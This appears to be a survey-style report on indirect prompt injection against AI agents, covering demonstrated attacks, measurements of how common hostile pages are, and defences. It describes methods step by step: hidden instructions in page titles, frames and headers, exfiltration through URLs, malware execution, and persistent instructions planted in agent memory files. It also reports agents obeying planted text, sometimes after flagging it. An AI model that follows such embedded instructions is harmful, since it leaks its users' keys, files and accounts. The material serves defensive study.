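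Zenity argues that no patch is possible because an agentic browser exists to read content and act on it. Zenity sells software for monitoring and controlling agents, so it benefits from this argument. But OpenAI came close to agreeing in December 2025, when it said such weaknesses were "unlikely to ever" be fully resolved, according to The Hacker News. Vendors can still close individual routes. OpenAI closed the one LayerX described, and Perplexity addressed earlier Zenity attacks on Comet that used meeting invitations to steal local files or take over a password manager.

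### A scraper that feeds a stronger agent

A scraper's safety depends on the model that receives its output. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* demonstrated this in ChatGPT by combining a page reader such as WebPilot with a second plugin that could read the user's mail. The page reader loaded a hostile page, and the model followed the page's instructions. It used the second plugin to fetch an email, put a summary of the email into a web address, and had the page reader open that address. Opening the address sent out the summary, even though the page reader had no access to mail.

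In June 2025, Backslash Security's *Simulating a Context-Poisoning Vulnerable MCP Server* applied the same idea to the coding tool Cursor. Backslash wrote a small scraper that could only return a web page's title and similar details, and connected it to Cursor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. A user asked Cursor to run the scraper on what looked like an ordinary blog post, but the post's title contained instructions. Cursor, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, then ran a shell command that read the user's OpenAI key from a settings file and sent it to the researchers.

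The scraper worked correctly throughout. It returned very little text, but a title is free text and can hold an instruction.

Cursor shows shell commands in a window as they run, and the model cannot turn this display off. But the display does not require the user to approve the command, and in the demonstration the key was still sent out. Backslash noted that someone scraping thousands of pages is unlikely to inspect each one, and that Cursor kept no history of commands by default. When Backslash added a written rule telling the model to distrust such commands, the attack failed on the next run. However, Backslash cautioned that models respond differently from one run to the next and that a dependable defence would have to be deterministic.

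Backslash sells security for AI coding tools, and its post includes no response from Cursor's maker. The ATLAS record, republished in PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via an MCP Server used by Cursor*, classifies the case as an exercise. In 2026, Cursor disclosed a similar but separate flaw, CVE-2026-31854, that could let instructions in web content influence its use of tools, according to PointGuard AI's *Cursor AI Coding Assistant Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection*.

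Splitting the work between agents doesn't prevent an attack if text still passes between them. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page posing as a guide to connecting business software contained instructions in tiny type. The model collected credentials and code from the user's files, then used a subagent with its own browser to send them to a hostile site. The operator needs a single inventory of capabilities for the whole chain, because the coding agent and its subagent could each seem safe when assessed separately, by appearing to lack something the attack needs.

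### From a page to a running command

An attacker who can run a command on the user's computer can get everything in the earlier cases and more. In October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Computer Use, which let its model operate a desktop, Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* tested whether a web page could make it run malware. The page asked the agent to download and start a supposed support tool. Claude clicked the link, searched for the downloaded file, made it executable, and ran it. The program connected to Rehberger's command server, a machine used to send orders to compromised computers.

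Rehberger's first attempts had failed. When the page instructed Claude to download the file with a shell command, Claude flagged the address as untrusted, but it did not object to clicking a link to the same file in the browser. The inventory should therefore record results as well as tools, including "can install a program" if the agent has any means of doing so. Anthropic's documentation already warned of prompt injection, and the post describes no fix.

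Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*, presented in May 2025, adapted a scam that criminals already used on people. In that scam, a web page claims that something is broken or that visitors must prove they are human. Clicking a button silently copies a command, and the page then tells the visitor to paste it into a terminal. Rehberger built a version for computer-use agents and tested it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent clicked the button, opened the terminal and ran the command. It occasionally refused, but almost never did after he made small changes to the page. Rehberger does not mention a response from Anthropic.

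A browser's sandbox normally prevents a page from running shell commands. In this case the page's script needed only clipboard access, because the agent itself pasted the command into a terminal. Without a terminal on the same desktop, the agent would have had nowhere to paste it. Rehberger recommended isolating the machine but warned that an isolated machine may still hold keys or source code worth stealing.

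The most serious result involved OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in late 2025 that runs on its user's computer and connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that began when a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page. Text on the page imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to organise its prompt, and the model then ran a shell command that downloaded and executed the researchers' script. OpenClaw did not ask the user for approval, and it ran the command in a sandbox only if the user had turned that on.

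McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, and they recommend the kind of filtering such companies supply. They blame OpenClaw's design more than agents in general, arguing that its developers treated security as optional. Zenity drew nearly the opposite lesson from Atlas, which failed despite its careful design. The two positions are easier to reconcile given the difference in possible damage. Atlas could misuse its user's accounts but had no access to her files, whereas OpenClaw's defaults gave an attacker access to the whole computer.

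MITRE (2026), which has no product to sell, examined the OpenClaw case using published research and reports no test of its own. For drive-by compromise of OpenClaw, it lists restrictions on tool use and tighter permissions as well as guardrails, while the general ATLAS entry links to only one measure. MITRE also describes a more traditional attack in which one click on a malicious link let a page change OpenClaw's settings and run commands on the computer, without having to manipulate the model. Developers can patch that kind of flaw, and McCauley and colleagues say OpenClaw's developers did so quickly. But about a third of the OpenClaw servers the team found exposed on the internet were running older versions.

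### Access the task did not need

Setting each request beside the access that the attack used brings out a pattern.

| Case | What the user asked for | Access the attack used |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT image leak | Read a web page | Loading images from any server |
| Brave on Comet | Summarise a Reddit page | Gmail and Reddit sessions |
| Trail of Bits on Comet | Summarise a web page | Gmail session, free choice of addresses |
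| LayerX | Win a puzzle game | GitHub session |
| Zenity, first attack | Sign up for a newsletter | WhatsApp session |
| Zenity, second attack | A similar small task | Amazon session, Rufus |
| Backslash on Cursor | Fetch a page's title | Shell, a key stored in a file |
| Claude Computer Use | Visit a web page | Downloading and starting programs |
| AI ClickFix | Visit a web page | Clipboard and terminal |
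| OpenClaw | Summarise a web page | Shell without approval or sandbox |

None of these tasks required the access that the attacker used. An agent with only the access its task required would have produced a wrong summary at worst. This is encouraging for simple tasks, but researchers tend to choose simple requests because they make the contrast more striking. Real work often combines steps that need different kinds of access. If the office assistant's user asks it to compare the chairs and then write to the cheapest supplier, it needs both the open web and the mailbox, and an operator can't remove either without breaking the task.

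### Instructions that outlast the page

In most of these cases the attacker's influence ended with the task, but in the OpenClaw demonstration the attacker achieved persistence, which MITRE defines as keeping access to a system across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions.

The researchers' script added instructions to a file called HEARTBEAT.md, telling the agent to check the researchers' server for new orders and carry them out. OpenClaw includes this file in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of every chat. By default, it also carries out any tasks listed in the file every 30 minutes. The attacker could then change the orders without the user opening the hostile page again. In one demonstration, the agent sent out all the keys and passwords for connected services, which OpenClaw stored as plain text.

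Here the agent, and anyone who hijacks it, can write to the file that governs its behaviour. Other files have the same weakness. In *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, Zenity altered SOUL.md, another file that OpenClaw carries from one session to the next, and used scheduled tasks to reinforce the change. Zenity also had the agent connect a new chat channel that the attacker controlled and could use to send it further instructions directly.

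If the agent has a memory, an attacker can do this without a shell. In an ATLAS case study, a researcher hid instructions in the header of a shared Google document. When the user asked ChatGPT about the document, it stored a list of false facts in its memory to use in all later chats. It did this without the user's approval, though it displayed a notice that its memory had been updated. The document remained in place and could do the same to anyone else who used it, which MITRE notes makes the source of a false memory hard to trace.

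OpenClaw made tracing even harder. MITRE found that it stored text from web pages, user commands and add-on output in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date. An instruction from a supplier's website could therefore be stored alongside the user's own preferences and look the same.

Attackers can use settings for the same purpose as memory. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* showed that an attacker could place an instruction in the field where users record how they want ChatGPT to respond. ChatGPT adds the contents of this field to every exchange. The instruction made ChatGPT leak each conversation through an image, so this version of the attack worked only while ChatGPT could still send data out that way. Rehberger compared it to the forwarding rules that intruders set up in a stolen mailbox.

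Some changes survive outside the agent. In Zenity's attack on the Claude extension, the script could share every file in the user's Google Drive with an attacker-controlled account. Deleting the agent and its memory would not undo that, so an operator removing an attacker's instructions must also check the accounts that the agent could reach. For the office assistant, these are the mailbox and the shared folder, where a forwarding rule or a new editing link would keep working long after the chair comparison was finished.

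## Estimating how often agents meet hostile pages

The largest count so far found instructions aimed at AI systems on about 8 web pages per million, so an agent that opened pages at random would rarely meet a hostile one. Most of the people who wrote these instructions seem to have wanted to annoy or repel automated visitors rather than steal from them. But agents don't open pages at random, and some attackers already place pages where agents are likely to look.

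### The largest count

The count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026 by Soheil Khodayari and three other researchers. They searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a named server, such as a company's website or one of its subdomains).

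The researchers searched by keyword because running a language model over so many pages would have cost too much. They collected phrases from earlier research and published attacks, such as ways of telling a model to disregard its instructions, and expanded these to 3,963 phrases by swapping verbs and nouns. The phrases matched 27,860 passages in Common Crawl.

Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The researchers grouped matches with the same wording and setting, inspected examples, and reviewed unresolved matches individually to determine whether each passage instructed a model or described such an instruction. However, they accepted every match in HTTP headers, the fields a server sends before a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

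They added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan internet-connected machines by numerical address and so find servers that no page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The researchers retrieved only matching results from these two sources, so the extra cases help describe the injections but can't be used to calculate how common they are.

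### What the instructions ask for

The researchers sorted the 15,387 injections by objective. Some have more than one, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Objective | Injections | Typical demand |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word endlessly |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page or reuse this profile |
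| Exposing bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in a form or job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Praise a product, cite this page, rank a candidate first |
| Data theft | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Nine of the 13 data theft attempts targeted only the model's system prompt, and the other four targeted secrets such as keys. Another 157 injections, counted under disruption, contained commands, for example to delete files or database tables.

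The researchers class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two are hard to separate. An owner who tells scrapers to output random numbers may have the same grievance as one who forbids AI training. Site operators themselves placed 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl, mainly to target scrapers. All these pages count as hostile, though few were aimed at the agent's user.

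The promotion row matters most for the office assistant. It covers passages such as a supplier's request that AI systems rank its chairs first, and promotion is more than a hundred times as common in this data as attempted theft.

### Which agents would read them

More than half of the injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers, mostly in a single made-up field addressed to AI. Another 1,996 were in structured data meant for search engines, 675 in code comments and 221 in page metadata. Only 4,608 were in the elements that make up the page itself.

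In January 2026, the researchers opened the pages containing this last group of injections in a browser. A person could have seen 236 of the 4,608. Styling hid 2,703, most often through low contrast, overlapping elements or a position outside the visible area. Nearly all the others had disappeared from their pages since October.

An agent's exposure therefore depends on the software between the page and the model. A tool that passes on the full server response can deliver any of these injections. An agent that receives only the text of page elements would miss those in headers, comments and metadata, and would encounter injections on at most about 2.7 pages per million. An agent that works from screenshots could have read the visible injections on 222 pages, or fewer than 0.2 per million, though some of the pages that had changed by January may have had visible injections earlier.

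In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published very different proportions, with 37.8% of injections in plain view. Much of the gap is probably because Unit 42 drew on its own records of web traffic and does not list headers as a delivery method. The lower figure therefore offers little reassurance to an operator whose agent works from screenshots.

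### Whether models obey them

The Common Crawl study also tested whether models follow these instructions. Researchers randomly selected 100 distinct injections, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers checked each answer by hand and found that the models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials (1.6%).

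| Form of the page | Instruction followed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The failures in the last column occurred because long pages exceeded what some models could process. These failures partly explain the low compliance rates for HTML and raw responses. The snapshot is better evidence that structure helps, because it caused few failures and compliance was still low. The researchers think structure helps because plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden.

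The plain-text rate may still be too low, because converting a page to text removes comments, and headers were never part of the page. If the 100 injections were hidden in much the same places as the rest, many would have been missing from the plain text, and the models must have followed more than 3.9% of those they could read.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the injected instructions most often, 4.2% of the time overall and 8% on plain text. The large open models followed 1.2% of the instructions. The medium-sized models and the two closed models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed 0.6%. The closed models pointed out the injection in a quarter of trials, and the small ones did so in a twentieth. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but obeyed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

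These models had no tools, so a successful injection could only corrupt a summary. The injections were also crude and not written for any particular system, so the trials provide little evidence about attacks designed for a specific agent.

### Whether the number is growing

Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published on 23 April 2026, describes a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly releases each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first searched for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the surrounding document, and then had people check the results.

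Google sorted what it found into pranks, helpful guidance, search optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious injections. One prank was an instruction to agents to change their tone of voice. As guidance, one site owner asked AI systems to add context to their summaries. To deter agents, one owner tried to lure them to a page that streamed endless text. The malicious injections included a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the files on a user's machine.

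Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious group grew by 32%. At that pace, it would triple in a year, but three months is a short period to extrapolate from. Google also published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google judged most of the malicious cases to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It found no significant use of the stronger data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025, though it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

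Of the Internet Archive's copies of the pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 66% of those from a year earlier already contained an injection, as did 77% of those from six months earlier and 93% of those from three months earlier. So perhaps a third of these pages acquired their injections during the year. This doesn't measure net growth, because the sample excludes pages that removed an injection before October 2025.

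According to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, Signals Corps later examined the headers of 217 million server responses from a 2026 release of Common Crawl and found nearly 8,000 sites with headers addressed to AI systems. This count isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's count of about 1,640 hosts with confirmed header injections, because Signals Corps included every header addressed to AI systems, and only some of those tried to manipulate them. One of the most striking examples, a header urging agents to run a command, belonged to a research project that sets traps for agents, and the command started a legitimate security scanner.

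### What the rate means for a working agent

The Common Crawl figures give a base rate of

$$b=\frac{9{,}676}{1.2\times10^{9}}\approx 8\times10^{-6},$$

or 8 pages per million. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would meet one about every 124 days, or three a year. If it obeyed 1.6% of the instructions, as the tested models did on average, it would follow one roughly every 22 years, probably by adding nonsense to a summary.

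Attempts at theft are far rarer. The 13 in the study were on 10 pages, and even if all 10 came from Common Crawl, the same agent would meet one about every 330 years. By the same estimates, a scraper that reads a million pages a day would meet eight hostile pages a day and one attempted theft every four months.

Hostile pages were heavily clustered, which these averages don't show. The 9,676 pages were on only 285 hosts, an average of 34 each, so an agent working through one of those sites could meet dozens in an afternoon, while most agents would meet none for years. Rates were low among the 10,000 most popular sites and highest between ranks 100,000 and one million. Shopping sites and job listings had higher rates even near the top of the ranking, so an assistant that compares products spends its time on one of the riskier categories of site.

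An operator can estimate the rate for her own agent by inspecting the pages it has read. If she finds no injections in $n$ independent pages, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. For an agent that reads 30,000 pages a month, a month without injections rules out only rates above 100 per million, more than ten times the Common Crawl figure. Ruling out rates above 8 per million would take about 375,000 pages without injections, which is about a year's reading for this agent. She would need more pages if some came from the same site, because those are not independent.

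### When attackers choose the pages

Random sampling would be a fair guide if hostile pages were scattered without regard to who might read them. Attackers have every reason to do the opposite. Say an agent reads $N$ pages a day, and a fraction $f$ of them come from searches or threads that an attacker has targeted, where a fraction $q$ of the results are hostile. The expected number of hostile pages a day is then

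$$N\left[(1-f)\,b+f\,q\right].$$

Suppose one page in a thousand comes from a targeted search, and one in ten of those results is hostile. The agent that read 1,000 pages a day would then meet a hostile page every nine days instead of every 124, almost entirely because of the targeted searches. These values of $f$ and $q$ are invented, since neither Common Crawl study measured them. But in 2007, about 1.3% of Google searches turned up drive-by downloads, which shows how readily search results can deliver such pages.

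Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) documents two attempts to reach agents through search. In the first, a website posing as a Python library's documentation was filled with terms that a developer's agent might search for when an installation failed. Hidden text and structured data stated that the agent needed a $3 licence key to fix the error, and included a card payment link. The page also offered payment in cryptocurrency. Ten GitHub repositories linked to this site and similar ones, under names suggesting tools for restaurant bookings, visa applications and sneaker releases.

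The fake library's site appeared at the top of the search results, but that is easy to achieve for a name the attacker has invented. An agent would search for the name only if it had already come across it, perhaps in one of the repositories. Getting the second site to rank highly would be harder because it imitated DeBank, a real service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

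Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them paid for the fake licence: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. The DeBank imitation deceived two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in different tests. It deceived none when the agent could compare it with the official site. Four models in 26 is 15%, far above the 1.6% in the summarising trials, but the real share is very uncertain because the sample is so small. The payment request also looked like a normal step in the task, whereas most text in the larger study was an instruction to abandon the task.

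Advertisements could serve the same purpose as search results. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad-review system to approve it. An attacker who got past such a system could pay to have a page shown widely, as the makers of drive-by downloads did. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of this working against a review system in use.

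Posting a comment costs an attacker less than buying an advertisement. In Common Crawl, users' comments and posts accounted for only 220 injections, on 127 pages. But Brave's demonstration against Comet needed only one comment, on a page that a user was likely to ask Comet to summarise.

### Attacks in earnest, or pranks

Unit 42 concludes that the technique is "being actively weaponized". Besides the advertisement, it describes twelve live cases, including pages with instructions for agents to make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Others include a personal website with instructions for AI systems to rate a job candidate as extremely qualified, and a blog with a request for the word "cabbage" five million times.

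Unit 42 grades severity by what an instruction would do if an agent carried it out, because it can rarely see whether an agent did. A single hidden instruction to an AI system to delete its database counts as critical, however unlikely it is to work. Attempts at data destruction made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections and attempts at unauthorised payments 6.2%, while nonsense output was the largest group at 28.6%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many detections these shares are based on. In the Common Crawl study and its two supplements, only about 1% of injections contained destructive or similar commands.

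In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint makes the stronger claim that similar wording across several sites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Several of his ten examples look more like jokes. One site forbids AI systems to answer questions about its content and asks for a poem about corn. A blogger asks to be credited by name and for the word "cows" to be inserted repeatedly. A third injection is labeled "AI funnies". Sewani interprets the label as cover in case someone inspects the code, but a simpler explanation is that the site's staff found the injection funny.

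Repeated wording is weak evidence of coordination. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, but it found no sign of coordination. People copy jokes and anti-scraping text, so popular phrases turn up on many unrelated sites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

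The vendors' lists also overlap, so adding up their cases would overstate the total. The site asking for $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's and Sewani's reports, and the running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. All three companies sell products meant to block hostile pages. Google also has an interest, since it sells AI systems that customers need to trust, but its judgement agrees better with the independent count than the vendors' do.

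The payment scam that Zscaler reported is the best evidence for the vendors' side, because it combined a plausible pretext with working payment methods and similar sites. It doesn't show that any agent paid outside the test. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that those payments came from earlier schemes. Human developers could also have visited the site and fallen for the same offer.

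*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, does not make this distinction. It states that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler reports no loss caused by an agent. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated.

The closest thing to a real victim appeared in October 2026. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security company Forever Security found a file in a customer's downloads folder that instructed coding agents to install malware and hand over session tokens. The file had a name that these agents look for when they need guidance about a project. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before serious damage occurred. The company assumes that a compromised website put the file there but could not confirm this,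 so it is unclear whether the case was a drive-by compromise. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are also developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

In these reports, some people have set up pages to make money from the attack, but most of the pages are pranks or self-defence. None of the reports identifies an agent in ordinary use that lost money or data to a hostile web page. Some losses may have gone unreported, since a user whose assistant chose the wrong supplier would have no reason to report anything. A page written as a joke can also do harm if it tells an agent to delete files and the agent obeys.

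### Pages the searches could not find

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so it largely lacks social media. It misses many of the places where strangers can write to an agent's user, and where several of the demonstrated attacks began. Google has left social media for a separate study.

One small study suggests that rates there could be much higher. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted 13,799 injections among 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is 10%, more than ten thousand times the Common Crawl rate. Keane, a master's student, published the work himself, and it contains an error. He reports an earlier rate of 18.85%, but his counts of 4,209 injections in 47,735 items give 8.8%. He attributes the difference between his two samples to bias linked to a single busy account. A network built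 for agents is also a poor proxy for the sites that people use. Still, the study shows that a rate from archived web pages is little guide to the rate on a platform where anyone can post.

**Unfamiliar wording** escapes any search for known phrases. The Common Crawl researchers found that 99% of injections told the model outright to drop its task, but they had searched largely for phrases that do this, so they could not have found many subtle injections, however common they were. A page like the fake Python documentation, which presents a payment as a routine step, might not contain any of the 3,963 phrases they searched for. The researchers also acknowledge that they missed text in other languages and instructions inside images.

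Some attacks exploit mistakes in legitimate companies' pages, so a search for hostile wording would miss them. Many software companies publish a file called llms.txt, which tells agents how to install and use their products. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes how researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 of these files. They found 237 references to software packages or web addresses that were missing, mistyped or out of date, many of which anyone could have claimed. The researchers registered some of them and supplied harmless test code, which the first agent ran within four minutes. In one case, someone else had already done the same with real malware.

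**Cloaked pages**, which show their hostile content only to agents, would look harmless in Common Crawl because its crawler identifies itself. The number of such pages is unknown. An attacker who can recognise agents has good reason to use cloaking, so an archive is least likely to contain the most carefully prepared hostile pages.

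## Deciding which sites and content the agent may trust

Operators can't know in advance which pages are hostile, so they need a rule for what the agent may read and where it may act. The rule can apply to whole sites, origins, parts of a page, authors or the user's task. Each choice lets some attacks through, and the stricter ones also block useful work.

### A task is not a list of sites

The office assistant's user asks it to compare three chair suppliers but doesn't say which websites to use. The assistant may need a search engine to find the suppliers, the manufacturer's site for a missing measurement and a courier's site for a delivery time. It discovers most of these sites as it works, because each page can lead to the next, so a list of allowed sites written beforehand will leave out some that the task needs. But if the assistant may follow any link that looks relevant, whoever writes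 the links can influence where it goes.

A page can also have several authors. The second supplier's product page might combine the supplier's description with customers' reviews, an advertiser's banner and a chat window from another company. The chat window is probably a frame, which is a separate web page displayed inside the first. A person can usually tell these parts apart by their layout, but much of the layout is lost when the software converts the page into text for the model.

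*DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, includes attackers who only buy advertising. One buys a banner and hides instructions in the description meant for screen readers, so the agent reads text that visitors never see. Another buys a pop-up with hidden text. The tests include 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit and 192 on a mock shop, and the user's request is always harmless.

Acting on a site also requires more trust than reading it. The user may be happy for the assistant to get a price from the site of a supplier she has never dealt with, but she wouldn't want it to enter her company's bank details there.

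### Approving whole sites

The simplest rule is an allowlist of domains that the agent may open. Software outside the model checks each address and refuses any not on the list, so the rule works whether or not the model recognises an attack. It keeps the agent away from sites that attackers own, such as the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found, and from servers set up to receive stolen data.

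An allowlist doesn't hinder an agent that checks the same three price lists every morning, but an agent that does open-ended research loses most of its value, since it can't find a new supplier until someone adds that supplier to the allowlist. The operator will then be tempted to widen the allowlist until it protects very little.

An allowlist doesn't block text that strangers write on an approved site, such as the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet. A company's own software is exposed too. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *IPI-proxy* cites, one crafted email caused the assistant to leak company data through images and links that the application fetched automatically. An operator can approve particular pages instead of whole domains, for example a shop's price list but not its review pages, though this works only if the shop keeps prices and reviews on separate pages.

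The list also depends on the code that checks addresses against it. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, May 2025) analyses the source code of Browser Use, a popular open-source browsing agent, and reports a way around its domain check and a way to steal credentials. The paper supports these findings with a working exploit and a CVE, an entry in the public register of software flaws.

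An approved domain name can appear in an address without being the host that the browser will contact. It can be the start of a longer name that somebody else owns, or it can fill the optional username field before the host. Code that only searches the address for the approved name would accept both. A check that examines only the first address also misses redirects, which Trail of Bits used against Comet. Developers can fix this kind of flaw completely with a check that reads the address exactly as the browser does, compares the whole host name with the approved one, and repeats the comparison after every redirect.

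When a Browser Use agent has to log in to a site, the model sees only a placeholder for the password, and the software substitutes the real value just before typing it. This keeps the password from the model's provider. But the model still decides where to type the placeholder, so a hostile page that tricks it into filling in a form could receive the real password. Only a check of the site that doesn't depend on the model can prevent this. Mudryi and colleagues also warn that the software may insert the wrong secret, because the model's output varies.

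### How an agent carries data between origins

Browsers use the origin, which combines scheme, host and port and is a stricter unit than the site. Two otherwise identical addresses have different origins if one begins with http and the other with https. The same-origin policy lets a script on one page read data from another page only if both pages have the same origin. The policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington.

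The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people, so the browser lets a user copy an order number from her mail into a form on another site if she chooses to. An agent can do the same copying without anyone having chosen it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The agent reads a source page, such as the user's bank account, and the content stays in its interaction history. It then moves to a sink page, where hostile text instructs it to enter what it read earlier. No script on the sink page accesses the source page, so the browser has nothing to block. The hostile text has much the same effect as a script, although it may be only a comment published on the site.

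Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) describes further leaks of this kind in agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent. Privacy Guides' *Trail of Bits Exposes Vulnerabilities in Agentic Browsers, Compares to Cross-Site Scripting* (2026) explains that the attacks work partly because the agent's requests carry the user's cookies, the small files that keep her logged in. In one attack, a page made the agent log the user in to the attacker's account, where she might enter private information, thinking the account was hers. In another, the personalised results of a search for nearby restaurants revealed roughly where she was. Trail of Bits did not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so users can't find out whether theirs was among them. Trail of Bits mainly advises developers to extend the same-origin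 policy to agents.

### Seven agentic browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, name the seven agentic browsers they tested. The two University of Washington researchers ran the tests in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages on two domains and placed some pages inside others as frames. They then gave each agent the same kinds of requests by hand to see what it read, whether it would type on a page, and what it remembered afterwards.

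| Product | Reads frames from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Types on the page when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
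| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four agents could both read across origins and write, which is what an attacker needs. The other three were stricter than the same-origin policy requires, since they ignored even same-origin frames. Firefox, for example, sent its model only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Copilot was the only agent that read tabs from several origins without asking, but it could not type on any of them, which left an attacker fewer ways to get the data out.

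The researchers carried out a complete data theft on Atlas. The user opens a hostile page that contains a frame from another site and asks the agent for a summary. Hidden instructions direct the agent to include the frame's content and enter the summary in a form, which then submits automatically. The attack also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying because advertisers' frames routinely appear inside other people's pages. An attacker would struggle to display someone's bank account inside a hostile page, because many private pages cannot be loaded inside other sites and browsers often withhold login cookies from frames.

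On Chrome, Claude and Comet, the researchers found the same openings but no injection that worked. They tried only simple injections, since developing persuasive ones was not their aim. Because they tested only the agents' behavior, they could not always tell whether a refusal came from the software's design or the model's training. This matters because better wording may overcome training, but an agent can't leak the frame's content if it never receives it.

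Some agents have abilities that would make a successful injection more harmful. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Because Claude for Chrome is an extension with access to all sites, it could also run scripts inside pages and frames of any origin. Anthropic blocks it from certain sensitive sites, such as banks, which protects those sites but does not reduce the risk of injection from the pages it reads.

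An agent's memory can carry information across origins without any injection. The test pages named animals that a fictional Alice liked. When the researchers later asked Comet for the full list, it combined answers from pages on different sites, so a page with false information would have added a false animal. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the more serious example of a phishing page that imitates a bank. The agent might recognise the page as fake but later give the user the phone number from it when she asks how to reach her bank.

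The researchers informed every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection. According to the paper, Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox did not reply. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's project website lists Firefox as having both declined and not replied, so it is unclear whether Firefox responded.

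OpenAI's objection has some merit. To test whether a page could direct the agent, the researchers told the agent to do what the page instructed, which few real users would do. But Zenity reported hijacking Atlas through ordinary requests the month the tests began, so an attack evidently doesn't need such a prompt. The paper advises users to avoid agentic browsers for now, while the website only advises caution, with a particular warning about Claude for Chrome. Both describe versions from early 2026, and these products change quickly. Gemini, for example, gained the ability to type during the study.

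### Measuring the leaks and labelling the data

The Washington tests showed which leaks were possible, and Wang and colleagues used a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often they happened. It has ten kinds of source page, including banks, pharmacies and mailboxes, and five kinds of sink page (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). Almost all the pages are synthetic. In each run, the agent does an ordinary task on a source page, then another on a sink page that contains an injection. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the private data that the attacker wanted.

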